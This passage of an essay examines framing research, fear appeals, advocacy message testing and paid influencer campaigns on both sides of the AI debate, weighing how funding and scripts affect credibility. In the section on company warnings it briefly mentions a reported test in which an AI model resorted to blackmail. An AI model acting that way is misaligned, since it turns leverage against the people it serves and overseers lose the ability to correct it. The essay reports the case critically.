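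Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and will take more risks to avoid a loss than to get a gain. Both groups had the same information, but "save" makes people think of everyone as dead already, so 200 survivors are a gain, while "die" makes them think of everyone as alive, so 400 deaths are a loss.

Emphasis framing draws attention to one aspect of an issue rather than another. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997), in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, showed people one of two television news reports about the same Ku Klux Klan rally. One report treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. People who saw the free speech report were more willing to let the Klan hold rallies, largely because they gave less weight to public order.

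The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman give a simple formula for attitudes in *Framing Theory* (2007). A person's attitude toward something is the sum of v × w over each aspect she considers, where v is how good or bad she thinks that aspect is and w is how much it matters to her.

Suppose a viewer is considering a law that would make companies test AI models before releasing them. She rates its effect on safety +3 and its effect on innovation −2. If she weights both equally at 0.5, her attitude is +0.5, so she mildly favours the law. A clip about AI accidents might change her weights to 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for innovation, raising her attitude to +2.0. A clip about falling behind China might instead change them to 0.2 for safety and 0.8 for innovation, lowering it to −1.0. She would then oppose the law even though her ratings of its effects hadn't changed.

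Equivalence framing is easier to criticise than emphasis framing. If "fails half the time" and "succeeds half the time" lead people to different decisions, at least one group is responding to the wording. With emphasis framing, a clip that reminds a viewer of safety may correct her for giving it too little weight or lead her to give it too much, and checking the clip's facts can't settle which.

### When frames compete

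People who see only one frame are easier to persuade than people who see several. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman tested adults and students on two issues, limits on urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They first asked other people to rate how persuasive various arguments were, and used the ratings to sort frames into strong and weak. Some participants then saw one frame, and others saw several, either on the same side or on opposite sides.

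When participants saw two equally strong opposing frames, they ended up with roughly the opinions of people who had seen neither. When they saw a strong frame and an opposing weak one, their opinions moved towards the strong one, and in some cases the weak frame pushed them further in that direction. Repeating a frame mattered much less than its strength. Chong and Druckman concluded that competition between frames changes their influence but doesn't eliminate it.

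This gives some reason to hope that promotional clips and warnings will cancel each other out. But a strong frame in these experiments is one that people find persuasive, whether or not its argument is sound. The participants also saw the competing frames together, whereas someone scrolling through a feed may see a warning on Monday and an advertisement two weeks later.

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated competing messages by days or weeks. Most people gave too much weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought hard about the issue when they first heard about it held steadier opinions. Few people think hard about a short clip they watch between two others, so the result gives both advocates and companies a reason to keep posting. It also supports the advocates' complaint that if they stop framing, the latest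 message people hear will come from whoever continues.

### Which messages would make people act

Advocates can test their frames before using them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a local representative. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, and want the public to demand tighter rules on AI.

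The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly. It also gives plenty of data, since each participant saw each message about three times on average. The researchers ran the survey on October 20 and 21, 2025, and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

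| Theme | Result | Further detail |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | In focus groups, people rarely connected their own job worries with political action |
| Children | Also high | The three messages did about equally well, and women responded especially strongly |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants |
| Inequality | Low | People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly |
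| Mental health | Low | One unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled the average down |
| Existential risk | Lowest | Fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 |

The abstract overstates the last result. It calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", and Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, a short summary on the think tank's website, repeats the phrase. According to the full paper, the theme came last or second to last in most groups, but not among the youngest adults, which might matter to someone choosing messages for TikTok.

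A ranking also can't show how strong any message is, because one theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. In Seismic's own survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about jobs. The comparison is rough because the questions differed. Still, people may worry equally about jobs and losing control of AI, yet find jobs a better reason to sign something.

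The study tested only three messages per theme, so one unpopular message could pull down a theme's result. In the mental health theme, that message was "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Participants chose the other mental health messages as best about as often as worst. Different wording might also have improved the result for existential risk, and the researchers call for further tests.

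The survey also measured what people said would make them act, not what they did. This matters most for jobs, the winning theme. People in the focus groups cared a lot about their jobs but often thought retraining was up to them. A message about jobs could therefore do best in the survey but lead more people to sign up for courses than to sign a petition.

The test measured how well the messages mobilised people, not how accurate they were, so a false message could have ranked first. Participants didn't say whether they believed the messages, and the researchers didn't check whether people understood AI better after reading them.

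The paper explains the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. It says that the death of Adam Raine, a Californian 16-year-old whose suicide led to a lawsuit over a chatbot, makes people think such deaths are more common than they may be. It then recommends vivid stories of real harm "regardless of how common they may be", because such stories move AI up the political agenda.

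A true story about one boy's death can be important to tell and still leave parents with a badly wrong idea of the risk to their own child. Here the advocates know this before they post it. Klenk defines manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the influence gives them good reasons, and by that definition, following the advice as it stands looks manipulative. A maker can keep the story and avoid most of the objection by adding that such cases appear to be rare, or that nobody knows how rare they are.

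The authors offer three psychological explanations for the poor showing of existential risk: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they have no experience of an AI catastrophe to compare it with. They admit that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI. A simpler explanation is that most people think a catastrophe is unlikely, as polls cited in the paper have found, and so have good reason to rank it below losing their jobs.

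*Rethinking AI literacy in higher education*, a study of 139 students, found that participants were much more concerned about concrete risks that the researchers named outright than about abstract risks or risks embedded in a scenario. A maker who dramatises a danger may therefore also have to name it.

### Fear needs something to do

Messages about lost jobs and messages about extinction both rely on fear. Kim Witte's influential *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) proposes that people first judge whether a threat is serious and could affect them. If it frightens them, they ask whether they can do anything that would work. If they think so, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the threat is exaggerated.

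*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined the results of 127 articles covering about 27,000 people. Frightening messages had a small effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, averaging 0.29 standard deviations. If we pick at random one person who saw the frightening message and one who didn't, the first will have moved further in the intended direction about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

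The average was 0.43 when a message also told people they could do something effective about the threat, and 0.21 when it didn't (about 62% against 56%, in the same terms as before). Frightening messages also worked better when they stressed that the danger was severe and personal, and when they recommended an action people had to take only once. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

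Other researchers are less confident that frightening messages work when they offer no feasible response. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening Communication*, limited their meta-analysis to experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to respond to it. They found that a greater threat changed behaviour only when people believed they could respond effectively. The two teams disagree about what happens without a feasible response, but both results support including one.

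For AI, it is difficult to find an action a viewer can take that would noticeably reduce the danger. Much of the research on fear appeals is about health, where a smoker can greatly reduce his own risk by quitting. A viewer frightened by a clip about superintelligence can sign a petition, which is at least a single action, but his signature will hardly change the chance of a catastrophe. A biomedicine graduate who had followed the debate since 2023 warned campaigners that he thought ordinary people would engage with a meme about AI risk and then lose heart because they couldn't influence anything.

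ControlAI's "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You" combines a mortal threat with an easy remedy. The research suggests that this is a good way to get people to act, but that doesn't justify exaggerating the remedy. "Millions of these messages might change a law" would be easier to defend than a title that lets one viewer think he can save himself in 17 seconds.

Sellers can use the same research more easily. "AI will replace you unless you learn to use it" describes a severe and personal threat, and the viewer has to buy a course only once. The message would work much the same way even if the viewer's job were safe.

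Some creators try to offer a remedy without overselling it. In *Can TikToks communicate AI policy and risk?*, a creator of one- to two-minute videos describes aiming for "skeptical optimism", acknowledging risks while looking for ways to reduce them. The creator also asked experts to spend 10 to 15 minutes a week checking drafts for accuracy and clarity, which can catch errors that audience tests miss.

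Fear can also lead people to think more carefully. *Empowering Adults with AI Literacy* (Cao, Lee and Peng, 2025), written for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, discusses short videos that teach adults about AI and use fear to encourage critical thinking. A campaign, by contrast, uses fear to get viewers to sign or buy something.

A video about voice-cloning scams might play a cloned voice begging a grandmother for money, then show her hanging up and calling her grandson on his usual number. The fear gives viewers a reason to pay attention, and they can all use the remedy the same day. For claims about AI progress, the equivalent would be to show an alarming clip and then ask how many attempts the maker needed. The right test of such a video is whether viewers get better at telling sound claims from unsound ones, because if they only become more suspicious, they will reject the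 sound ones too.

### The case for crafting the message

Defenders of strategic framing argue that every clip has a frame, and that a true message does no good if nobody hears it. The first point doesn't make all frames equally fair, as the shove in the subway car showed. The second is stronger, because choosing the duller of two equally fair frames doesn't help viewers. If jobs and extinction are both real concerns but people will listen only to a clip about jobs, that clip may teach them something true that they would otherwise have missed.

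In *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018), the Cambridge philosopher Stephen John rejects the idea that scientists have simple duties to be transparent, open, sincere and honest. His main example is "Climategate", when hackers published the private emails of climate scientists in 2009. The emails showed scientists arguing, talking in shorthand and worrying about presentation, and many people took this as evidence of fraud. Much of it was normal, but it looked scandalous to people with an idealised picture of how scientists work.

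John argues that more openness can destroy trust that experts deserve if the audience judges them by a false picture of their work. Sincerity doesn't guarantee good communication either, because listeners need a scientist's professional claims to meet her field's standards of evidence, and her private hunches may not. Her duties to the public therefore depend on what will help people learn from experts.

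This could apply to METR's chart of AI progress. A viewer who hears that many of the human task times are estimates might conclude that METR made the whole thing up. Full disclosure would then have left him with a worse understanding of the trend than if he had only been told that newer models keep completing longer tasks.

John's argument offers advocates little support, however. It allows a speaker to hold something back so that listeners end up with better-founded beliefs, but not to get more signatures. It also relies on scientific institutions that check what their members claim, and YouTubers have no such institution. An AI researcher who says she thinks everyone will die is being sincere, but John's reasoning gives her a reason to add that this is her own judgement rather than an established result.

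His argument is also dangerous, because a speaker who decides that her audience can't cope with the whole truth has a stake in that decision, and nobody can correct her if she keeps her reasons to herself. How much audiences can cope with is an empirical question.

### Inform, not persuade

Blastland and colleagues (2020) take nearly the opposite view. Their *Five rules for evidence communication*, published in *Nature*, begins with "inform, not persuade". They object to the common advice that scientists should win people over with stories and emotion, because people may stop trusting experts who seem to be steering them. Their other rules are to offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainty, state how good the evidence is, and warn people about misinformation in advance.

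They also give practical tips, including one for equivalence framing, which is to use the positive and negative versions together. "The model succeeds at half of these tasks and fails at the other half" is only a few words longer than either version alone. The clip is still framed in other ways, but its maker doesn't have to choose whether viewers think of successes or failures.

Emphasis has no such easy solution, because an issue has too many aspects to mention them all. Blastland and colleagues advise communicators to address their audience's questions and concerns, which is a good reason to talk about jobs. If viewers want to know whether AI will take their jobs, an accurate answer informs them. That answer must also include the evidence that AI won't, which an advocate looking for recruits might prefer to leave out.

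The rule suits people who already have an audience. Patients read a leaflet about their operation because they need to, and journalists will report unemployment figures even when they are dull. A creator with 200 followers can follow all five rules and still inform nobody. She can open the clip with a joke or a striking image to get attention, and then try to change minds only with evidence, presented as plainly as she can.

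### Saying what you believe

Nate Soares thinks advocates are wrong about what works. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which helped pay for the creators' bootcamp in Berkeley. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that people who fear extinction should say so, loudly and often. He thinks listeners pick up on embarrassment, so people who treat the idea as shameful teach others to do the same.

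He describes a dinner with an elected official where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official told them of much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping everyone out, and thought it could start in as little as three years. The guests had softened their message for someone who already believed the stronger version.

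Soares also blames mild messages for the failure of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required, roughly, that AI companies file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say explicitly that AI could cause human extinction. They didn't, legislators weakened the bill further, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters, a friend of his, concluded that a slightly milder bill might have survived, but Soares concluded that politicians had taken it for an attempt to protect established companies from competition. He says people notice the mismatch between believing that everyone might die and asking for an annual report, and it makes them suspicious.

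He admits that he and his friend each read the same events as support for what they already thought. Others who followed the bill believe tougher wording would have given its opponents more to attack. He recalls expecting his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public debate, though he says this may be hindsight.

Soares's best evidence is the praise that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky received for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Unlike most people who quote endorsements, Soares also reports the requests that failed. Few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and most of the AI workers and elected officials they approached declined to comment. Reporting this is good practice when evidence is selected,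 but people willing to read a whole book about extinction, or discuss it over dinner, are not a random sample of the public.

This may be why Soares's conclusions differ so much from those of Trippenbach and colleagues. Soares watched influential people respond to a long argument, while Trippenbach and colleagues asked strangers to compare short messages on a screen. A blunt warning could work well with the first audience and badly with the second. We can learn little from either kind of evidence about a one-minute video by a creator whose followers already like her.

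Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is possible but unlikely can say so as plainly as someone with a more extreme view. MIRI's president uses "courage" to refer to what people are willing to say, and he accepts that an arrogant tone can put listeners off.

A former organiser at PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, came to a similar conclusion after trying the alternative for about a year. The plan was to recruit people for any reason and expect them to come to worry about extinction later, as people who become vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral arguments. But the recruiting itself failed. When a Facebook group of about 80,000 people opposed to generative AI in art shared PauseAI's material, nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention.

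The organiser didn't know why. Artists may have seen PauseAI as outsiders with another agenda, and one group's disappointments don't show that the approach can't work. But the organiser also objected that success would have pushed the movement in the wrong direction, which doesn't depend on the numbers. Artists who care about copyright could settle for licensing fees and then have no reason to help slow AI down.

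Trippenbach and colleagues see the same risk in their own plan. They hope anger about present harms will lead to broad safety rules, but acknowledge it could lead only to age limits for chatbots. The organiser now thinks extinction should be at the front of everything PauseAI does. When the group protested against Google DeepMind for breaking safety commitments, it used signs and speeches to present extinction as a major reason the broken promises mattered.

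### Leading with jobs when the worry is extinction

Suppose an advocate believes extinction is by far the greatest danger from AI. She has read that messages about jobs do better in tests, so she posts a thirty-second clip about office work and asks viewers to sign a petition. Everything she says about jobs is true, and she believes it. Is she deceiving anyone?

Having a motive other than the one a message appeals to does not by itself make the message manipulative. Someone who cares mainly about the climate can campaign for a bus lane by telling commuters that it will get them to work faster. If it does, they get what they wanted, and few would feel cheated to learn that she cares most about the climate. People often support the same law for different reasons, and politics would hardly work if they all had to state their deepest motives first.

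The bus lane is fair because it delivers what the campaigner promised. The advocate's petition has to meet the same standard, and it may not. Trippenbach and colleagues list the measures they hope for: safety testing before release, independent audits, liability, transparency and protection for whistleblowers. They derive this list from the debate about chatbots and suicide. Such rules could plausibly protect children, but they would do little to protect the job of an accountant whose employer buys a system that has passed every safety test. These policies therefore fit a message about jobs, the theme that did best in the survey, less well than a message about children.

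If she uses the accountant's fear for his job to get him to sign a petition for a law that won't protect it, she is misleading him, even though each sentence in her clip is true. His position is much like that of the voters in Gorin's story about the climate candidate. A petition for retraining funds or notice before layoffs would be different, because those measures would help him.

Her choice of subject can mislead viewers in another way. People reasonably expect someone warning them about AI to mention the worst danger she knows of. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 50% chance that she takes extinction seriously. He assumes that she would lead with jobs 20% of the time if she takes it seriously, and always if she doesn't. When she leads with jobs, his estimate should fall to about 17%, even though extinction is her main concern. If she chose jobs to keep him from suspecting that, her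 choice seems clearly deceptive.

This problem disappears if viewers know how she chose the subject. Someone who makes a series on AI and work, or answers a question about it, implies nothing about what she fears most. The same is true of a campaigner whose profile says she works to prevent human extinction, if viewers are likely to see it. Few people check the profile behind a clip in their feed, so she would do better to mention her worry in the clip. She could say, "AI could take your job, and I'm worried that it could do much worse," which takes about five seconds.

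That sentence might lose her some signatures. If it would lose her most of them, people were signing because of a belief she knew was wrong. The same goes for an AI company that promotes its products with stories about curing cancer while it lobbies for weaker rules on chatbots. Cancer patients may well benefit from AI, but they should be able to tell whether those rules affect their treatment.

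## Who is speaking and who pays

An advocate tells viewers something useful about herself when she admits that she worries more about extinction than about jobs. Viewers would also learn a lot from knowing who paid for her clip, because what a person says is evidence only if she might have said something else.

Suppose a doctor posts a video saying that an AI note-taking system saves her an hour a day, and viewers initially give the system a 50% chance of working well. If she is independent, she might recommend it 60% of the time when it works well and 10% when it doesn't. Her recommendation is six times as likely if the system works well, so viewers should become 86% confident that it does. If the maker pays her, she might recommend it 95% of the time when it works well and 90% when it doesn't. That ratio falls to 1.06, and viewers should be only 51% confident.

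Viewers often can't tell whether a doctor is paid or independent. If they think both are equally likely, her recommendation should leave them 61% confident in the system. It should also raise their estimate of the chance that she was paid from 50% to 73%, because paid doctors recommend things more often. If she is in fact independent, other doctors' secret payments have greatly reduced her credibility, so honest creators have a selfish reason to want labels on paid posts.

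The discount applies only to the paid doctor's word. If she also films the system writing accurate notes, viewers can judge the footage as they would any selected evidence, whoever paid for it. Payment also doesn't make a claim false. Viewers who hear her recommendation end up at 51%, not below 50%. To count it against the product, they would need a further reason, such as makers of bad systems paying more doctors.

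### Scripts about China

In 2026, American lifestyle influencers began praising the US AI industry between posts about family routines and productivity. Build American AI, a nonprofit, paid for some of the posts praising the industry. It is funded by Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums). WIRED exposed the campaign in May, and IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarised WIRED's findings.

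The early posts were cheerful. Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, wrote on April 1 that the country should invest in American technology to stay ahead and create jobs. Her post carried an ad label but didn't name the advertiser. Someone later edited it to mention a partnership with Build American AI, according to The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* (roughly, "American nonprofit paid for a social media campaign supporting AI").

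The campaign then turned to China. Marketing agencies offered creators $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese progress in AI as a threat to Americans. WIRED learned this from an employee of one agency, SM4, and from several creators who had received offers. In a sample script, the creator says she has just found out how hard China is trying to overtake the United States, warns that China might get her children's data and take American jobs, and declares that she is on "Team USA".

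"I just found out" is the most misleading part of that script. Viewers hear a parent sharing news she came across and found alarming, but the sponsor wrote the line for her. She would say the same words whether China was six months behind or six years. Some creators turned the offer down because they disliked the focus on China or didn't want to turn lifestyle videos into political messages.

IBTimes UK describes the US as ahead in the most advanced models and China as catching up quickly, so a creator who looked into the subject could have reached the sponsor's conclusion by herself. Viewers needed to know that this creator got it from the sponsor instead.

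*The Influence Machine*, an unsigned newsletter article from itbb, reports that the brief asked for women with left-leaning audiences. If so, the sponsor wanted messengers whose followers would have been suspicious of the same message from an investor.

OpenAI said it had no corporate ties to Leading the Future or Build American AI and hadn't funded either. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among the super PAC's main donors, along with the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Palantir, a data analysis company, also denied funding the groups, though the newsletter lists a Palantir co-founder as a backer. A company's denial may be accurate and still give viewers little information about how its executives spend their own money.

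### Following the links

In November 2026, Model Republic published Philip Dowdell's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, which described a much larger set of posts. He found that over more than a year, more than 80 influencers on X had shared links to a series of articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Some articles defended selling Nvidia's chips to China, while others attacked "AI doomers" or accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being "woke". Only three of the articles he found were cautious about AI.

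Dowdell concluded that the influencers were "likely" paid through Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company. He started from their links, which sent readers through a tracking address called mycreator.studio before delivering them to the article. His conclusions are not all equally secure:

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The posts belonged to organised campaigns | They shared a tracking address whose links carried codes for the creator and the campaign | Documented |
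| Urban Legend ran the tracking | Many links ended in pages tagged "urban_legend", and a creator who had confirmed working for the company used links that passed through the same address | Strong inference |
| Urban Legend paid the influencers | Its terms from 2023 promised fees for clicks, sign-ups or donations, and one frequent poster advertised for others to become paid influencers | Likely, but without payment records |
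| Build American AI was a sponsor | One post carried an ad label and mentioned the group | Documented for one post |
| Nvidia paid | The company stood to gain from chip sales | Not established |

The personal tracking links suggest that somebody was counting each influencer's clicks, since an influencer who shared an article only out of conviction would have had little reason to use one. The terms promised fees only for results, so an influencer whose followers ignored the link may have earned nothing. This kind of contract can encourage exaggeration even without a script, because creators earn more when their wording gets more people to click.

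Some of the articles may also have been paid for. Trending Politics, a conservative news site, filed four of its five articles in these campaigns under "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells articles as advertising, ran an unsigned piece praising the sale of Nvidia chips to China. Urban Legend created its first link to that piece within two and a half hours of publication. A reader who saw an influencer recommend an independent-looking article might therefore have counted two endorsements when there were none.

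Radauskas (2026) dropped the word "likely" from the title *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics*. TechRadar also dropped it from *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*, although the article itself uses "allegedly" and reports that the investigators found no conclusive evidence linking Nvidia to the payments. By shortening the claim, the campaigns' critics presented an inference as fact, much as creators do with laboratory results.

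In an earlier case, the evidence of payment is much weaker than a tracking link. In January 2026, the day after President Trump approved the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, influencers began attacking a Republican bill that would have let Congress review such exports. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* argues that they all seemed to be reading from the same script. Near-identical wording is good evidence that posts have a common source, but political activists also copy talking points without being paid.

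The investigators have their own interests. The Midas Project, the group behind Model Republic, campaigns against what it sees as irresponsible conduct by AI companies, so it is likely to scrutinise the industry's influencers more closely than ControlAI's. But Dowdell published the data behind his November investigation, so sceptical readers can check the links themselves.

### Who pays for the warnings

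The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, is one of the safety movement's larger sponsors of online content. It had funded 30 projects by April 2026, and its application form mentioned plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. That monthly sum would pay for 20 videos at Build American AI's rate for videos about China.

Through its *Digital Media Accelerator*, the Future of Life Institute invites creators to propose a video series, a newsletter or a daily news channel. Its published terms require those it funds to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". That wording is loose enough that one creator might name the institute aloud at the start of a video, while another mentions it only at the bottom of a description that few people open.

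Since September 2026, the accelerator has prioritized three topics: the industry's "race-to-replace" and how to change course, harms and incidents from advanced systems, and the possibility of losing control of AI. A creator who writes every word herself could still struggle to win a grant for a video arguing that AI companies aren't racing to replace anyone.

ControlAI pays to reach other people's audiences, as it did when it sponsored an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow*. Green's view was milder than his sponsor's, and he pointed out that he had also run unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That record is some evidence that the money didn't buy his opinions. But a viewer who saw only the sponsored episode wouldn't know about it, and would also need to know whether ControlAI had any say over the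 script.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's money for the Berkeley bootcamp came with fewer conditions, since fellows chose their own subjects. One organiser, who works at the institute, told Transformer he hoped the bootcamp would eventually produce more views per dollar than advertising. Unless a fellow mentions it, people who see her video can't tell that an organisation that expects AI to kill everyone paid part of her rent that month.

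### Reach, topic and script

People often call all of these arrangements "paid content", but the payments buy different things.

| What the money buys | Example | What viewers should discount |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Advertisements that put a message in front of more people | The impression that the message is everywhere because many people agree |
| A topic | The Future of Life Institute's priorities; the Frame Fellowship's rule that 60% of output cover AI's effects | The creator's choice of subject, as a sign of what she thinks matters most |
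| A script | Build American AI's sample lines about China | Everything the creator presents as her own opinion or experience |

Paying to promote videos a creator has already made does the least damage to her testimony, because she decided what to say before the sponsor was involved. But the sponsor can still choose which videos to promote. If she has made nine videos that are skeptical of AI risk and one that expresses fear of it, an advocacy group that promotes only the fearful one misrepresents her views, even if it leaves the video unedited.

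A sponsor who pays for a topic can also get a predictable conclusion without asking for it. If 30 out of 100 creators believe AI could cause a catastrophe, a group that funds ten of those 30 will get ten sincere warnings, even though the other 70 creators disagree. The funded creators may then drift from their own views if they hope for another grant. The Future of Life Institute is "especially eager" to fund people who will discuss AI safety regularly. This is a sensible way to build an audience, but it gives creators a continuing reason to please the sponsor.

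Paying for a script is the hardest arrangement to defend, because viewers assume the creator is saying what she thinks. Viewers don't feel deceived when an actor in a toothpaste commercial claims to love toothpaste, because they know he is acting, but they can be deceived by a scripted creator whom they see as a friend.

### When a company warns about its own product

When an AI company promotes its own models, it is both the speaker and the one who pays. Viewers expect its demonstrations to promote its products, so its praise for its own model should do little to persuade them unless they can check it. Warnings are more confusing because a company that tells the public its technology could be catastrophic seems to be speaking against its own interests, which would normally make the statement stronger evidence.

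Critics say the warnings serve the company after all. A product that could threaten humanity must be very powerful, which appeals to investors. Regulation could also protect large companies that can afford lawyers from small competitors and from free, openly available models. The blogger fromjason argues that Hank Green's AI videos repeat what technology executives have been telling Congress and so help a few billionaires control the technology. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in technology make a similar accusation against the safety movement, whose proposed rules they expect to favour Anthropic.

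Some facts support them. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the biggest donors to AI safety, were early investors in Anthropic. Anthropic is also the only disclosed donor to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation and describes its work as a fight against "Big Tech". Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* points out that Anthropic was itself worth $380 billion. Anthropic responds that good governance needs more scrutiny of every AI company, including Anthropic.

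*The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by the blogger thezvi, replies to the marketing charge. It points out that AI companies discourage their employees from talking about existential risk, mostly through social pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. If companies wanted to spread fear, they would hardly silence their most frightened employees, and those employees wouldn't have to resign to speak.

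This is a good argument against the idea that companies want as much fear as possible. It works less well against the subtler suspicion that executives want to control the warnings. A company that cared only about its image would approve its chief executive's essay about managing great danger, because the essay can make the company look responsible. It would discourage a frightened engineer's post that makes the company look reckless.

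Resignations are more persuasive. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the people building AI "earnestly believe" in the danger. Forlini (2026), an AI reporter at Fortune, counted more than 150 million views within two days but complained that he hadn't explained what anyone should do about the danger. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Employees don't usually give up money for a company's marketing, so his decision is hard to explain unless he meant what he wrote.

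But Coxon's sincerity is evidence of what Coxon believes, and only indirect evidence about AI. Someone who thinks AI will never amount to much is unlikely to take a job building it, so AI companies employ many people who already expected it to be enormously powerful. Their fear may come from that belief, or it may come from what they have seen at work, in which case it should count for a good deal.

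The industry's spending is also evidence against a common plan. OpenAI's president helps fund a super PAC that opposes strict rules, while Anthropic gave $20 million to the other side, according to itbb. The newsletter also reports that OpenAI's chief executive once told senators that companies building the most capable models should need a licence, and that OpenAI had stopped saying so publicly by early 2025. A cynic could say that each position suited the company at the time. If so, neither is much evidence for or against licences.

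Viewers do better to consider what kind of warning a company is giving. "We have built something almost too powerful to release" is also a boast, and a company might say it about an ordinary model. Anthropic's report that its own model resorted to blackmail in tests is less likely to be advertising, particularly since customers were meant to trust that model with their email. Outsiders can also repeat such an experiment, and once they do, the company's motives matter much less.

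Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticised its safety practices, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. He worries instead that many people in the safety movement are "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. On this view, company ties influence which remedies people leave out rather than how strongly they warn.

### The charge of a manufactured movement

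David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said in November 2025 that Americans distrust AI because of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by billionaires. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. She traces much of their money to a few donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and puts the total at more than $1 billion. She sees these organisations as a top-down movement rather than a grassroots one.

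Weiss-Blatt's account of who funds these organisations matters. Viewers who hear the same warning from a think tank, a YouTuber and a university laboratory may count three independent opinions, when one donor pays for all three and may have chosen them because they agreed with him. The three can still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Sacks also claims that the money created public distrust, which needs separate evidence. In *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) reports that Sacks cited a survey in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the US thought AI did more good than harm. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 gives the same figures, along with 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. It would be odd for the Dutch figure to be lower than the American one if American propaganda explained the latter.

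The $1 billion covers efforts to study and reduce the risk as well as publicise it. If the Future of Life Institute spent its full $100,000 a month on creators, a year's spending would be about a tenth of one per cent of that sum. The public's worries also don't fit Sacks's theory. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that people fear cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the billionaires talk about extinction. He added that rich people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". Open Philanthropy, the largest donor on Weiss-Blatt's map, said that it supports nonpartisan work on the risks and also wants people to enjoy AI's benefits.

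Andreessen made a ruder version of the charge when the Berkeley bootcamp opened for applications, calling AI doomerism "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". Most of the fellows and organisers were unbothered when Transformer asked whether they were manufacturing a movement. One fellow, Camden, conceded that the bootcamp fitted "the technical definition". Another, Wyn, replied that artists have always needed resources and that audiences still decide whether they connect with the work.

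Wyn is right that funding can't make people like a video, and a funded fellow can be as sincere as an unfunded one. But viewers judge a movement partly by its size. If 60 people start posting about AI in the same month, a viewer who doesn't know about the bootcamp may think 60 strangers became interested independently.

Andreessen's own side has the same problem. Build American AI, which his money helps to support, has boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer found that it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000, or about a dollar per supporter, on advertisements asking people to help America "beat China" by leaving their contact details. The people on the list are real and may well agree with the message, but their number mostly reflects the advertising budget. A group with twice as much money could have collected many more names without changing anyone's mind. Build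 American AI is also a type of nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors.

Andreessen may be right about the bootcamp despite his hypocrisy, but its funding doesn't excuse his list. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, blames the money on both sides for polarising the subject. She says policymakers now either embrace or resist AI safety, when they should give more attention to AI's effects on civil rights.

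### What the law requires

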